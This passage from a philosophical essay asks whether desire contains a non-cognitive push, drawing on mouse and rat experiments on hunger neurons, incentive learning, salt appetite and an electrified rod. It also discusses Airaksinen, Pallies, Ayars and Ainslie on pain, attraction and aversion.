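Zachary Knight, whose laboratory made the recordings, first suggested that the cells mainly control the search for food. In an announcement from his university, UCSF (2015), he compared this to deciding to go to the grocery store rather than deciding to take another bite. Once food is present, its taste could drive eating instead, just as it leads people to eat dessert when they are already full. This combines the two theories naturally, since a push would drive the search for food and a pull would drive the eating. But taste cannot fully explain eating, because a well-fed mouse eats little of the chow that a hungry one devours.

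The recordings measured the combined light from many cells, so they could also have missed a minority that became more active at the sight of food. Chen and colleagues thought this unlikely to be the main explanation. They had also recorded from the cells' connections to the paraventricular hypothalamus, a region through which AgRP neurons are known to promote eating, and those connections also became less active when food appeared. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* (2015) includes recordings of individual cells, among them an AgRP neuron whose firing dropped sharply once a hungry mouse began to feed.

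Chen and colleagues also proposed that mice learn to eat so that hunger doesn't come back. Finding food relieves the unpleasant feeling, but the relief doesn't last unless the mouse eats. Later recordings confirmed that the cells' activity stays down only if the mouse eats, after which signals from the gut keep it low. On this account, the mouse is like a patient who keeps taking antibiotics after she feels better because she knows the infection may return. Discomfort would still explain why the mouse eats, but only through what it had learned to expect. An expectation can be wrong, which makes it cognitive, so a non-cognitive push would no longer explain eating, the activity it was supposed to explain best.

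The same laboratory then found evidence for a different answer, that the hunger signal has effects that outlast it. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) used light to activate the cells in well-fed mice with no food in the cage, then turned the light off and offered food. One minute of light raised the amount the mice ate from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. Longer stimulation had a larger effect, up to about half an hour, and after an hour of it the mice ate nearly as much as mice that had fasted overnight. A 30-minute gap between the light and the food reduced the effect only modestly.

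Mice also worked for food after the light went off, in a test where each pellet required more lever presses than the one before. After an hour of stimulation, they pressed the lever that delivered food 223 times on average, and a lever that did nothing 28 times. The effect does not seem to be common to all bodily drives. When the researchers activated thirst neurons while water was available, mice licked the spout about 500 times, compared with 3 times for unstimulated mice. An hour of the same stimulation before the water arrived did not change how much they drank. Thirst apparently has to continue to make a mouse drink, while hunger can start a meal and then stop.

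Learning alone does not easily explain this. When the food arrived, the mice had gone up to half an hour without stimulation or food, and the hunger had not returned, so they had no obvious reason to expect it to. Chen and colleagues did not record the cells after these long periods of stimulation, so some activity might have lingered. In earlier recordings, however, 31 of 33 cells returned to normal immediately after about five minutes of light. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* (Chen, Essner and colleagues, 2019) attributed the lasting effect to neuropeptide Y, another substance that AgRP neurons release.

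### Whether the lasting effect is a push

Chen and colleagues believe the lasting effect is that food becomes more rewarding. They offered mice two calorie-free gels, one strawberry and one orange. On four days, they stimulated the hunger cells for half an hour before giving each mouse the flavour it had liked less. The mice came to prefer that flavour. In a separate experiment, mice ate a new kind of pellet after one session of stimulation. They went on overeating those pellets on later days without stimulation, although they had plenty of chow in their home cages.

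A difference in timing may explain why mice liked the gel but avoided flavours paired with hunger-cell activity. Betley and colleagues' mice tasted the flavour while the cells were active, whereas the mice in the gel experiment tasted the gel just after this unpleasant signal had stopped. They may have liked the gel because they associated it with relief, so the experiment doesn't rule out the relief theory.

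Another experiment is harder to explain by relief. Chen and colleagues gave well-fed mice a lever that used light to activate their hunger cells for five seconds. Mice that had learned to use the lever with food in the cage pressed it often, alternating with eating, and ate 1.5 grams in a session, compared with 0.39 grams when the researchers disconnected the light. They kept pressing even in a session without food. Mice that had only ever had the lever without food pressed it no more than mice whose cells did not respond to light. If the mice had been pressing for the relief that came when each burst of light ended, it should not have mattered whether they had learned to use the lever with food present. They behaved more as if they were working up an appetite before eating.

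A 2021 review, *Obesity*, calls it "still controversial" whether these cells promote eating through reward or through relief, and suggests the answer may depend on whether food is available. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, and it means that Airaksinen was too quick to class hunger as simply painful. It also gives some support to the idea that the traveller's stew smells better by morning. If hunger leads her to eat by making food more rewarding, its cause is bodily and doesn't depend on her beliefs about stew. But it still moves her through the food's attraction, rather than through a separate push.

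The search for food is a better place to look for such a push, because the cells are most active when no food is in sight to attract the animal. *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking* (2021) reports that mice that had lost most of these cells soon after birth were worse at finding food in a maze and in a board with baited holes, though they performed normally in a water maze and in tests of learned fear. But both food tests required the mice to remember where food had been, and a remembered meal can attract an animal too. If discomfort pushed a hungry mouse to search, we would expect the mouse to accept any way of ending the discomfort. The mice that ignored the lever for turning off their hunger cells did not, though they may simply have failed to learn that anything other than food could stop hunger.

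## Two experiments on rats: a desire that must be learned and one that appears at once

A rat that learned to press a lever for food while well fed often doesn't press any faster when it is hungry until it has eaten that food while hungry. In another experiment, rats had always avoided a lever that had only ever been followed by a mouthful of disgusting brine, but they went straight to it once their bodies were short of salt. Bodily states seem to affect action by two routes, only one of which depends on the animal having learned how good the food is in that state.

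### How to tell whether a rat has a goal

A rat that presses a lever and gets sugar may look as if it wants sugar and believes that pressing will produce some. In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed explaining an animal's action this way only if experiments showed that it came from a rational interaction between a belief about what the action causes and a desire for that outcome. A rat acting on such a belief and desire should press less if pressing stops producing sugar, or if it stops wanting sugar. Psychologists call an action that passes both tests goal-directed.

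Many actions that look purposeful fail the test for belief. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that pecked at a small visual signal because food had always followed it. The experimenters then changed the rules so that a peck cancelled the food. The bird gradually stopped pecking, so food followed the signal again, and the bird went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, the trials on which it held back and ate should have taught it to hold back, but they started it pecking again.

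To test for desire, experimenters change the value of the outcome, usually by making it worse. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for sugar solution. Away from the lever, the experimenters either make the rat ill after it drinks the solution or let it drink its fill. They then return it to the lever, which no longer delivers sugar, so the rat can't discover during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. If it presses less than rats that still like the solution, it must be combining what it knows about the lever with what it now thinks of the sugar. If it presses as often as they do, the press is a habit in much the sense that Hull intended, set off by the sight of the lever regardless of the sugar's value.

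This procedure, called outcome devaluation, shows that the same movement can have different explanations at different times. Rats with moderate training usually press less after devaluation, while rats with extensive training often press as much as before. But Iguchi et al. (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found that rats responded to devaluation only in the middle of their training, not early or late. We therefore can't tell from the amount of training alone whether a rat is pursuing a goal.

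The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that no single experiment can refute the claim that an animal acts on a belief and a desire. Heyes and Dickinson agreed, and described how an experimenter could easily go wrong. Dickinson and his colleague Gerard Dawson had found that switching rats from hunger to thirst affects how hard they press for sugar solution only if they have already drunk the solution and eaten food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who expected thirst alone to make the rats press harder might see no increase and wrongly conclude that they had no goal, when thirst alone had not changed how much they valued it.

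### Learning what food is worth when hungry

*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the thirst experiment in more detail. Hungry rats could press a lever for sugar water or pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made them thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. These rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, even though thirst gave them an obvious reason to prefer the drink. Other rats had received sugar water and pellets while thirsty in earlier sessions, with no lever or chain in the cage. In the test, they pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain.

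Bernard Balleine showed in 1992 that the same thing happens when only the level of hunger changes. According to the review *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, rats that learned to press while well fed did not press more when they became hungry, and rats that learned while hungry did not immediately press less when they were full. Both groups changed their rate only after they had eaten the food in their new state. Dickinson and colleagues repeated the second finding in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*. Among rats no longer short of food, only those that had eaten the pellets in that condition pressed less. The effect also depended on how long the rats had trained, as we would expect if long practice turns pressing into a habit. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* reports similar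 learning in mice after an increase in food restriction.

Dickinson and Balleine called this process incentive learning. In *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action* (1994), they concluded that an animal has to learn the value of an action's outcome by consuming it while hungry or thirsty, because hunger and thirst do not set that value directly. *On the origin of the reward function* puts the finding in an evolutionary setting. Evolution may make food rewarding from birth, but animals learn much of what they know about the states in which a food is worth more or less.

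These results are hard to explain if hunger simply pushes the rat to act. The newly hungry rat has the drive and knows that the lever produces food, so if the drive supplied the desire in the belief-desire pair, the rat should press faster. Hull's theory also implies that it should do so without having to eat anything first. The rat seems to lack an up-to-date estimate of what the food is worth. When Chen and colleagues stimulated AgRP neurons in mice, the mice did press eagerly for food, but they ate the pellets as they earned them and so could have learned what the food was worth.

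It is less clear whether the rat learns a desire or a belief. Dickinson and Balleine wrote that it learns the value of the food, which suggests that eating the pellets while hungry creates a stronger desire for them. But perhaps the rat already wanted tasty things and has now found out how tasty pellets are when it is hungry. In that case the meal has changed a belief, much as a doctor might change the headache patient's mind about the healer. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour at the lever. Either way, hunger affects pressing through something the rat has learned, and this can be out of date. A rat that has just become hungry underestimates how much it will enjoy the pellets.

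People make such errors too. The LessWrong post retells Dickinson's story about a holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick in the evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was near enough to the stalls to see the fruit, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. His illness had already changed how he would react to watermelon, but he had planned his morning based on its old value.

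A bodily state may also act more directly when the food is close. Balleine noticed this in rats that had to press a lever or pull a chain and then push open a flap to reach the food. Rats that had trained hungry and were now full pressed the lever often but did not go through the flap. Rats that had trained full and were now hungry pressed slowly but went to the food tray frequently. The change in hunger had therefore affected their behaviour at once, but only at the last step. The smell of food behind the flap could explain this. However, the researchers later studied the difference deliberately and again found that incentive learning mattered only slightly for actions just before the food and more for earlier ones.

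Goal-directed action often requires incentive learning, but this requirement is not universal either. In one experiment, thirsty rats learned to work for both sugar solution and salt water. Those that then became hungry needed no special preparation to favour the action that had produced sugar.

### The salt lever

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, looked for the opposite result, a change in motivation that required no new experience of the outcome. They chose salt because laboratory rats have normally never been short of sodium. They fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid into the mouth. From time to time a metal lever slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and then a pulse of brine about three times as salty as seawater entered the rat's mouth. A second lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by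 a sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing.

The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall. After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that produce a salt appetite by mimicking the brain's signals of sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers again, without any brine. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it within seconds, then sniffed and gnawed it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. None of them had tasted the brine since the injections.

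The rats still ignored the lever that predicted nothing and were no keener on the sugar lever than before, so the drugs had not simply made them excitable. When Robinson and Berridge later gave them the brine again, the rats licked their lips and paws, as rats do when they taste something pleasant. These reactions were 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day. After five days with as much salt as they wanted, the rats partly returned to avoiding the brine lever, though they had not tasted the strong brine since the day of the test. Their attraction to the lever had therefore depended on their bodily state at the time.

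Learning was still necessary. The rats had to know that the lever meant salt, or it would have interested them no more than the third one did. Robinson and Berridge explain that the rats remembered the *taste* the lever predicted, rather than how good it had been, and that their brains combined this memory with their need for salt when the lever appeared. So the attraction depended partly on an expectation, which was false on the day of the test because no brine followed. But the rats could not have learned from their past that brine would be good, and that part of the attraction came from the state of their bodies.

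The results may differ because Balleine's rats had to press a lever to get food, while for Robinson and Berridge's rats the lever signalled brine that arrived whatever they did. An arrangement in which a signal precedes an outcome regardless of the animal's behaviour is called Pavlovian, after Ivan Pavlov's experiments on salivating dogs. Dickinson and Balleine had already proposed that hunger and thirst act directly on the power of such signals, without incentive learning. Robinson and Berridge note that in earlier experiments, rats with a new salt appetite did not work for salt until they had tasted it again.

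The LessWrong post suggests another explanation: the body's needs may act directly on what an animal expects within seconds but not on what lies a few steps ahead. The salt lever appeared for eight seconds, and the brine followed the instant it withdrew, whereas a rat that pressed for food still had to walk to the tray and open the flap. This explanation fits the results with the flap, which also gave access to food that the rat had to work for. The two explanations are compatible, and a signal right next to a reward may be the clearest case of both.

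Whichever is right, the salt rats' behaviour would not pass Heyes and Dickinson's tests. Gnawing the lever did not cause the brine to arrive, and Robinson and Berridge did not look for evidence that the rats believed it did. The rats resemble the pigeon in this, which pecked at a signal for food even when pecking meant it got no food. The rats were clearly motivated, but a belief about how to get salt need not have been part of what caused them to gnaw.

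### "Wanting", liking and cognitive desire

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, calls the attraction the salt lever acquired *incentive salience*. He also calls it "wanting", in quotation marks to distinguish it from ordinary wanting. A thing with incentive salience is hard to ignore, and the animal approaches it and may try to eat it. Ordinary wanting, or cognitive desire, is for a goal a person has in mind and usually expects to like. *Liking* is the pleasure of the thing. If Nora decides to buy tea tomorrow because she remembers how good it was, she has a cognitive desire. If the smell from a colleague's cup suddenly makes her want some, this is "wanting". If she enjoys the first sip, she likes the tea.

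These states usually occur together, but Berridge claims that they can occur separately because they rely on partly different brain systems. He and Terry Robinson (not the Mike Robinson of the salt experiment) reviewed the evidence on dopamine, a chemical messenger that many scientists had linked to pleasure. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) concluded that dopamine produces the incentive salience of rewards, not pleasure or the learning of what predicts a reward. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, treated "wanting", liking and learning as three separable parts of reward, and counted cognitions under learning. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Terry Robinson added that large and robust brain systems produce "wanting", while smaller and more fragile ones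 produce liking.

In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), a later general statement of his view, Berridge traces it to two of the incentive theorists who followed Hull. Dalbir Bindra proposed that a signal for a reward takes on some of the reward's power to attract. Frederick Toates added that this power depends on the animal's bodily state.

Drug experiments give some support to a separate process for signals. *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes* (Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues, 2011) reports that after dopamine receptors were blocked in rats, a signal for food no longer made them approach the food or work harder for it. Incentive learning did not depend on dopamine in the same way, as the title indicates. The role of dopamine in salt appetite is less certain. Robinson and Berridge found that the lever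 and the salt appetite together produced signs of intense activity in the dopamine system, more than the appetite alone. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, one of the regions most involved, had no effect on salt appetite.

The salt experiment also does not separate "wanting" from liking. Over 80 per cent of the rats made some of the licking movements that indicate pleasure while the lever was out, before any brine arrived. They may have approached the lever because the taste they remembered had begun to seem pleasant, just as the traveller's stew smells better by morning. To show that an animal can "want" something without liking it, researchers needed a stimulus that stayed unpleasant.

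### A rod that gives shocks

Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, put rats in a cage with an electrified rod that stuck out about nine centimetres from the wall. They had made neurons sensitive to light in the rats' central amygdala, a small region deep in the brain that helps give rewards and threats their motivational importance. Whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod, a laser switched these neurons on. Control rats received the same light, but their neurons did not respond to it.

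The control rats touched the rod once or twice and then kept as far away as they could. Most of them pushed bedding towards it, as rats do to bury a threat. The stimulated rats kept returning to the rod, taking an average of five shocks in the first 20-minute session, seven in the second and eight in the third. Most of them also chewed it, which shocked their mouths and tongues. By the third day they spent an average of 81 seconds chewing it.

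The stimulated rats also made an effort to reach the rod. When Warlow and colleagues placed a large opaque block in the way, all five stimulated rats in this test climbed over it. When the experimenters put them back, they climbed over again, about five times each in a session. Five control rats crossed once or not at all. In another test, rats could poke their noses into a hole to hear a sound that had accompanied their encounters with the rod. The stimulated rats worked much harder for this sound than for one they had heard in their home cage, even though the rod was out of sight. These groups were small, but a twitch that the laser produced in the jaw or legs would not easily explain this behaviour.

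The pleasure of the laser does not seem to explain why the rats put up with the shocks. When Warlow and colleagues let rats switch on the laser by touching a metal spout, only 7 of 29 did so to any great extent. Three of these came from a separate experiment with sugar and cocaine, and the four from the rod experiment were no more attracted to the rod than the other rats in it. The laser probably did not dull the pain either, although Warlow and colleagues allow that it may have numbed the mouths of a few rats. Stimulated rats flinched from each shock just as the control rats did. In a separate experiment, where a tone warned of a shock that the rats could not avoid, the same stimulation made them freeze for longer when they heard the tone, which we would not expect of a painkiller.

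On a day without the laser, every stimulated rat tested touched the rod at least once, but after the first shock they almost stopped chewing it. Seven of the eight touched it less than half as often as before, and they began to push bedding at it. They could evidently recognise that the rod was harmful, yet with the laser on they had kept returning to it through about 20 shocks in three days. *Wanting what hurts*, a follow-up study, found that stimulating only neurons with D1 dopamine receptors was enough to produce the attraction.

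Warlow and colleagues warn against concluding that the rats wanted pain. The rats hovered over the rod and sniffed at it rather than throwing themselves on it, and sometimes seemed to hold a paw back before they came too close. The researchers think the rod itself had become fascinating. The shock was part of what made it so, because an identical rod without electricity never attracted the rats, and neither did a wooden block. Their best explanation is that the laser magnifies the motivational importance of things that already matter to the rat, and that the situation helps determine whether this leads to approach or fear. If so, the stimulation strengthened the rat's motivation without itself determining what the rat would do.

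### Whether this is a push or a pull

Russell's push was an impulsion away from a present discomfort, which is hard to recognise in either experiment. The salt rats may well have felt some discomfort, but they approached a piece of metal, and the shock-rod rats approached a thing that caused discomfort. If we go by the direction of movement, incentive salience looks like the attraction from the future that Russell rejected, or at least like an attraction to something in plain view.

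But a desire that draws an agent toward its object can still be a push. In the sense that matters for the belief-desire model, a push moves an agent independently of reasons and of seeing the object as good. For example, a man who gave up smoking years ago might notice a packet of cigarettes on a friend's table. He no longer expects to enjoy one and can think of no reason to smoke it, but his eyes keep returning to the packet, and his hand is halfway there before he stops it. If he really sees nothing good in smoking one, his attraction to the packet meets the definition of a push.

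A defender of the good-based theory of desire can reply that the cigarettes *appear* good to him, just as a straight stick in water appears bent to someone who knows it is straight. The shock rod may have appeared good to the rats in the same way. This reply is worth taking seriously, because an appearance can persist even when we know better. But if "appears good" means only that the thing attracts, she has just renamed the push. To say more than this, she needs some evidence besides the animal's pursuit of the object that the object seems good to it.

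In the salt experiment, the licking is such a sign. In the shock rod experiment, the signs suggest the opposite, since rats flinched when they touched the rod and most would not work for the laser alone. Warlow and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the same kind of stimulation made rats pursue sugar more eagerly without increasing their facial signs of enjoyment. Pleasure and seeming good may not be quite the same thing, so these findings don't rule out that the rod seemed good to the rats. But the shock rod is better evidence than the salt lever for an attraction that doesn't depend on the object's apparent merits, although it took a laser in the brain to produce that attraction.

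### Whether the attraction can be mistaken

In *Pleasure and Desire*, a blog post about his book *Explaining Our Actions* (2025), the philosopher Peter Carruthers challenges the idea that desire is non-cognitive. He thinks pleasure represents what is good for the organism, in the sense of adaptive value, and displeasure represents what is bad for it. When a person considers eating an apple, her brain responds to the imagined apple with some pleasure, which becomes part of how she represents eating it. For Carruthers, that representation is the desire. Because it represents the apple as having a certain value, it can be correct or incorrect, much as a belief can. He therefore denies that desires have the direction of fit that most philosophers give them.

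On Carruthers's account, the man who feels an impulse to return to the refrigerator after a large dinner has a mistaken desire if more food would do him no good. But Carruthers says that every desire also includes an automatic motor urge, which leads to action unless the person inhibits it. This urge can't be mistaken, because it only moves the person to change the world and doesn't describe it. It has little to do with making decisions, though it affects them indirectly. Holding back an urge takes effort and is unpleasant, and a person may take that unpleasantness into account.

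Carruthers's account fits the salt rats well. The lever made them think of the taste of salt, and because their bodies were short of sodium, they responded to that thought with pleasure, as their licking suggests. The resulting desire was correct because the rats now needed salt, just as their earlier disgust was correct when they didn't. On this view, we don't need a separate push to explain why they approached the lever.

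The shock rod is harder for Carruthers to explain. If the rats felt no pleasure at the prospect of the rod, they had no desire for it in his sense, and only the motor urge is left to explain what they did. But an automatic urge to move towards a thing does not easily explain behaviour as flexible as climbing over a block that hid the rod, or poking a nose into a hole in an unfamiliar cage to hear a sound. Carruthers would do better to say that the rats did feel pleasure in anticipation, and that it misled them. He already distinguishes the pleasure of looking forward to something from the pleasure of having it, and none of the tests measured how the rats felt as they approached. A laser could make the brain represent a harmful rod as valuable, just as a match held to a thermometer makes it show the wrong temperature for the room.

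This answer is coherent, but it shows that "non-cognitive" can mean either that a state cannot be mistaken or that it does not change when the animal learns better. On Carruthers's view, the attraction to the rod is cognitive in the first sense, because a misleading pleasure would be mistaken. Yet repeated shocks did not correct the attraction while the laser was on. In Balleine's rats, by contrast, one meal in a new state was enough to change how hard they worked. Someone predicting whether a rat will touch the rod again needs to know whether the laser is on, and knowing what the rat has learned about the rod will not help much.

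## Pain and unrequited love: whether positive and negative desire share a push

Rats pursued a rod that hurt them only when a laser stimulated their brains, but Airaksinen thinks ordinary positive desires also contain a push. He argues for this from the case of pain.

### The argument

We can set out the argument in three steps:

1. Pain drives people away without going through their reasons, so negative desire contains a push.
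2. Positive and negative desire are not two different types of state. They stand symmetrically to their objects.
3. Positive desire therefore contains a push too.

Airaksinen describes pain as coercive. It can grow until it is intolerable and the sufferer goes into shock, whatever she thinks about it. By contrast, people can accept or decline pleasure while agreeing that it is desirable. They lose interest in it, and too much of it can become painful. Airaksinen maintains that nobody loses interest in pain and that pain never turns into pleasure, though he acknowledges that some people seem to seek it.

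Airaksinen also offers a case of hopeless love. A man loves Mary, who loves anybody but him. The man knows this, but no reasoning makes his love less urgent. Airaksinen finds it hard to say whether the man's desire is positive or negative, but he thinks its urgency is undeniable. He concludes that positive desire contains a drive that is neither cognitive nor voluntary and does not depend on reasons. The case could support this conclusion even if the argument from pain failed, because it does not depend on a symmetry between positive and negative desire.

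### From a toothache to a library fine

Pain seems to push people regardless of their reasons. A woman lying awake with a toothache may know that the tooth is not dangerous and that the dentist opens at nine, but want relief just as much. Her reasons still affect what she does. Airaksinen grants that people accept some pain for the sake of something good, and in the morning the woman will sit still while the dentist drills. But she may grip the arms of the chair, which suggests that she is still resisting the push.

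A toothache, however, is an extreme example of negative desire. A man who would rather not pay a library fine also has a negative desire, but nothing coerces him. He returns the book when he happens to be passing, can explain why he wants to avoid the fine, and would stop thinking about it if the library abolished fines. The toothache therefore supports only the claim that *some* negative desires contain a push. Even if positive and negative desire were symmetrical, it would follow only that some positive desires contain one.

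### Two descriptions of one desire

Airaksinen says little in direct support of the symmetry. The nearest thing to a defence is his earlier discussion of a rich man who wants more money. We can describe the man as wanting more of a good thing or as lacking the money he wants, and Airaksinen thinks the difference is merely verbal. Descartes held a similar view. Ayars (2024), in *Attraction, Aversion, and Meaning in Life*, quotes his remark that a man who seeks riches necessarily avoids poverty. Similarly, anyone who wants pie also wants not to be without pie.

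But this defence of the second step undermines the first. If every desire is negative under some description, wanting an ice cream is negative too, because it is also wanting not to go without one. We can learn nothing from the toothache about negative desires in this broad sense. If we reserve "negative" for desires that resemble the wish to escape pain, the toothache is relevant again, but redescribing the wish for an ice cream does not make it one of them.

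Airaksinen's own contrast between pain and pleasure also makes the symmetry look doubtful. He adds that positive desires aim at enjoyment and negative ones at relief, which he considers emotionally neutral. He could reply that only the objects of desire differ, not the desires themselves. Running from a bear and sheltering from drizzle may express the same type of desire, even though the bear is much worse. This is fair, but if the coercive force belongs to pain and not to the structure of desire, we have no reason to expect it in a desire for something that isn't painful.

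### Ants, television and a reluctant professor

Several philosophers now argue that attraction and aversion are different attitudes, even when the same event would satisfy both. Daniel Pallies argues for this from well-being in *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires* (2022). Many philosophers hold that getting what we want makes our lives go better and not getting it makes them go worse, in each case in proportion to how strongly we want it. Pallies thinks no single attitude fits this description.

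He strongly desires not to be covered in ants. If a clumsy ant researcher spilled a bucket of them on him on his way to work, he would be much worse off than someone who didn't mind ants. But on an ordinary walk without ants, he is hardly better off than that person. He would also love to be on television. A reporter who stopped him for an interview would make him much better off than someone who didn't care about television, yet he is hardly worse off than that person on all the mornings when nobody stops him. Pallies gives rough numbers, with zero as the position of someone who has no such desire:

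| Desire | If satisfied | If frustrated |
|---|---|---|
| Not to be covered in ants | +1 | −5 |
| To be on television | +5 | −1 |

Strength doesn't determine both columns, because the stronger desire would then have the larger number in each, and neither desire does. Pallies explains that he is strongly averse to ants but only weakly attracted to being free of them, whereas he is strongly attracted to television but only weakly averse to going without it. Most desires mix attraction and aversion. Someone who badly wants clear skies usually likes the thought of sunshine and dislikes the thought of cloud.

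Wayne Sumner objected that distinguishing positive from negative desire achieves nothing. We can describe a person as wanting it not to rain, as averse to rain, or as wanting a dry afternoon, and the same afternoon satisfies her in each case. Pallies replies that one person may dread clouds while another delights in the prospect of a clear sky. Dread and delight are different states, even if the same weather would satisfy both people. The reply works equally well against Descartes, who inferred that there is only one passion because the two descriptions always apply together.

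The same distinction has appeared in work on ill-being, which is about what makes a life go badly rather than just not very well. Ayars observes that failing to win a million dollars tomorrow would not be bad for someone in the way that a toothache would. The person would only miss something good. Chris Heathwood and others have developed theories on which a person's life goes badly when things happen that she is averse to. On such a view, having a toothache is bad for her because she is averse to it, whereas not winning the million only leaves an attraction unsatisfied.

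Shelly Kagan, who had asked desire theorists for an account of ill-being, worried that someone could be both attracted and averse to the same feature of a thing, which would then be both good and bad for her. Pallies doesn't find this so strange. He imagines both looking forward to and dreading a long car journey with an old school friend with whom he no longer has much in common. He thinks the journey may be good and bad for him at once.

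Ayars is more interested in what makes a life feel meaningful. Imagine a professor who teaches only to avoid getting fired, marks essays only so that her students won't be angry, and does research only because she fears insignificance. She may avoid all these things and still wonder what the point was. Another professor, drawn to the work by the prospect of doing it well, has something the first one lacks, even during long periods when the work isn't pleasant. Ayars thinks this is because being attracted to something involves seeing it as good, while being averse to something involves only seeing it as bad, so the first professor can hope to escape what she fears but sees nothing good ahead.

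Together, these examples make it hard to maintain that positive and negative desires are the same type of state. But the examples are about how desires affect a life, and the two attitudes may still move people in the same way. Ayars describes two guests at a party who cross the room to talk to a stranger, one drawn to the stranger and the other afraid of seeming antisocial. Ayars accepts that each guest's preference for talking to the stranger may be enough to explain why they crossed the room.

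Ayars calls attraction a pull and aversion a push, but she uses these words only to indicate direction. On her theory, the first professor is averse to failure because she sees it as bad, and this aversion is not a push in Airaksinen's sense.

Attraction and aversion could therefore be different attitudes that both contain a push, just as tea and coffee are different drinks that both contain caffeine. But Airaksinen has examined only pain, and finding a push in aversion to pain wouldn't show that attraction contains one too.

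### One kind of state in two forms

Other philosophers have tried to explain the difference between attraction and aversion while still treating desire as a single kind of state. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Neil Sinhababu defends a version of the belief-desire model in which desire takes two forms that differ in the feelings that accompany them. If a man wants a delicious meal, he is delighted when he finds that he can have it and disappointed when he can't. If he wants not to miss his flight, he feels relief when he learns that he will catch it, and anxiety or dread when it seems that he won't.

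This is close to what Airaksinen needs, because both flavours motivate action in the same way. But they share only this power to motivate, which every defender of the belief-desire model already attributes to desire. The man may run to the gate because missing the flight looks so bad to him. Ayars makes a different objection, that Sinhababu describes the effects of attraction and aversion without saying what they are. Something about wanting a meal ought to explain why getting it brings delight and not just relief.

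Timothy Schroeder's learning-based theory of desire, which he later developed further with Nomy Arpaly, treats positive and negative desire as symmetrical. To desire something is for one's brain to treat it as a reward, and to be averse to something is for one's brain to treat it as a punishment. Suppose a girl wants her father's approval and he smiles when she shares her toys. The smile produces a learning signal that makes her more likely to share again. If she is averse to scolding and he scolds her for shouting, a different learning signal makes her less likely to shout again.

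But the symmetry is in what the girl learns, which doesn't show that anything pushes her to seek approval. Schroeder also assigns reward and punishment to different brain systems, so a discovery about how punishment works need not apply to reward. Ayars accepts that Schroeder may be right about the brains of creatures like us, but finds it hard to believe that a creature that couldn't learn also couldn't find anything attractive or aversive.

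The psychiatrist George Ainslie goes furthest in bringing pain and pleasure together, and he rejects the assumption that pain coerces people by reflex. A toothache makes the sufferer want to escape it, but also makes her pay attention to it. *Pleasure and Aversion* (Ainslie 2009) proposes that attending to pain is rewarding for a moment. By a reward, Ainslie means anything that makes a creature more likely to repeat what it has just done, even if it isn't pleasant.

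His explanation relies on how people and other animals value future rewards. In many experiments, their choices fit a hyperbolic formula:

present value = value if immediate ÷ (1 + *k* × delay)

Here *k* is the degree of impatience. Suppose that *k* is 1 per minute, and that a woman can have a reward worth 4 or wait four more minutes for one worth 10. Ten minutes before the smaller reward is due, it is worth 4 ÷ 11, or 0.36, to her, and the larger one is worth 10 ÷ 15, or 0.67, so she intends to wait. When the smaller reward is in front of her, it is worth 4 and the larger one is worth 10 ÷ 5, or 2, so she takes the smaller one. If every minute of delay reduced the value of a reward by the same proportion, she would never change her mind in this way.

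A large but brief reward can therefore tempt people when it is close, even if they would reject it from a distance. Ainslie arranges experiences by how long the temptation and its aftermath last. A binge lasts hours or days. The urge to bite a fingernail lasts seconds, and a person who gives in to it may have trimmed the nail that morning to prevent this. Ainslie suggests that pain repeatedly tempts its victim to attend to it for a fraction of a second. The cycle is too fast for her to notice its phases, just as a rapidly flickering light looks steady, so she feels drawn into the pain and wants to escape it at the same time.

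If Ainslie is right, pain competes for attention in the same "marketplace" as everything else, rather than bypassing the process by which people choose. His theory also gives Airaksinen some unexpected support, since the urge to attend to pain moves a person without making the pain look good. But this urge draws her into the pain, so it differs from the push in Airaksinen's first step, which drives her away.

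The evidence for the theory is mostly indirect. Ainslie cites a brain-imaging study in which painful heat affected roughly the same regions as ordinary rewards do. Some researchers think these regions respond to anything important. Ainslie replies that one of them, the striatum, becomes more active when a reward or punishment arrives and less active when either unexpectedly fails to arrive. A missing reward is important too, so a region that responded to anything important should become more active in both cases. The finding counts against their explanation, but it isn't evidence of a rapid cycle. Ainslie allows that separate brain centres working at the same time might produce the same combination of attention and avoidance.

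### Eating and fear from neighbouring sites

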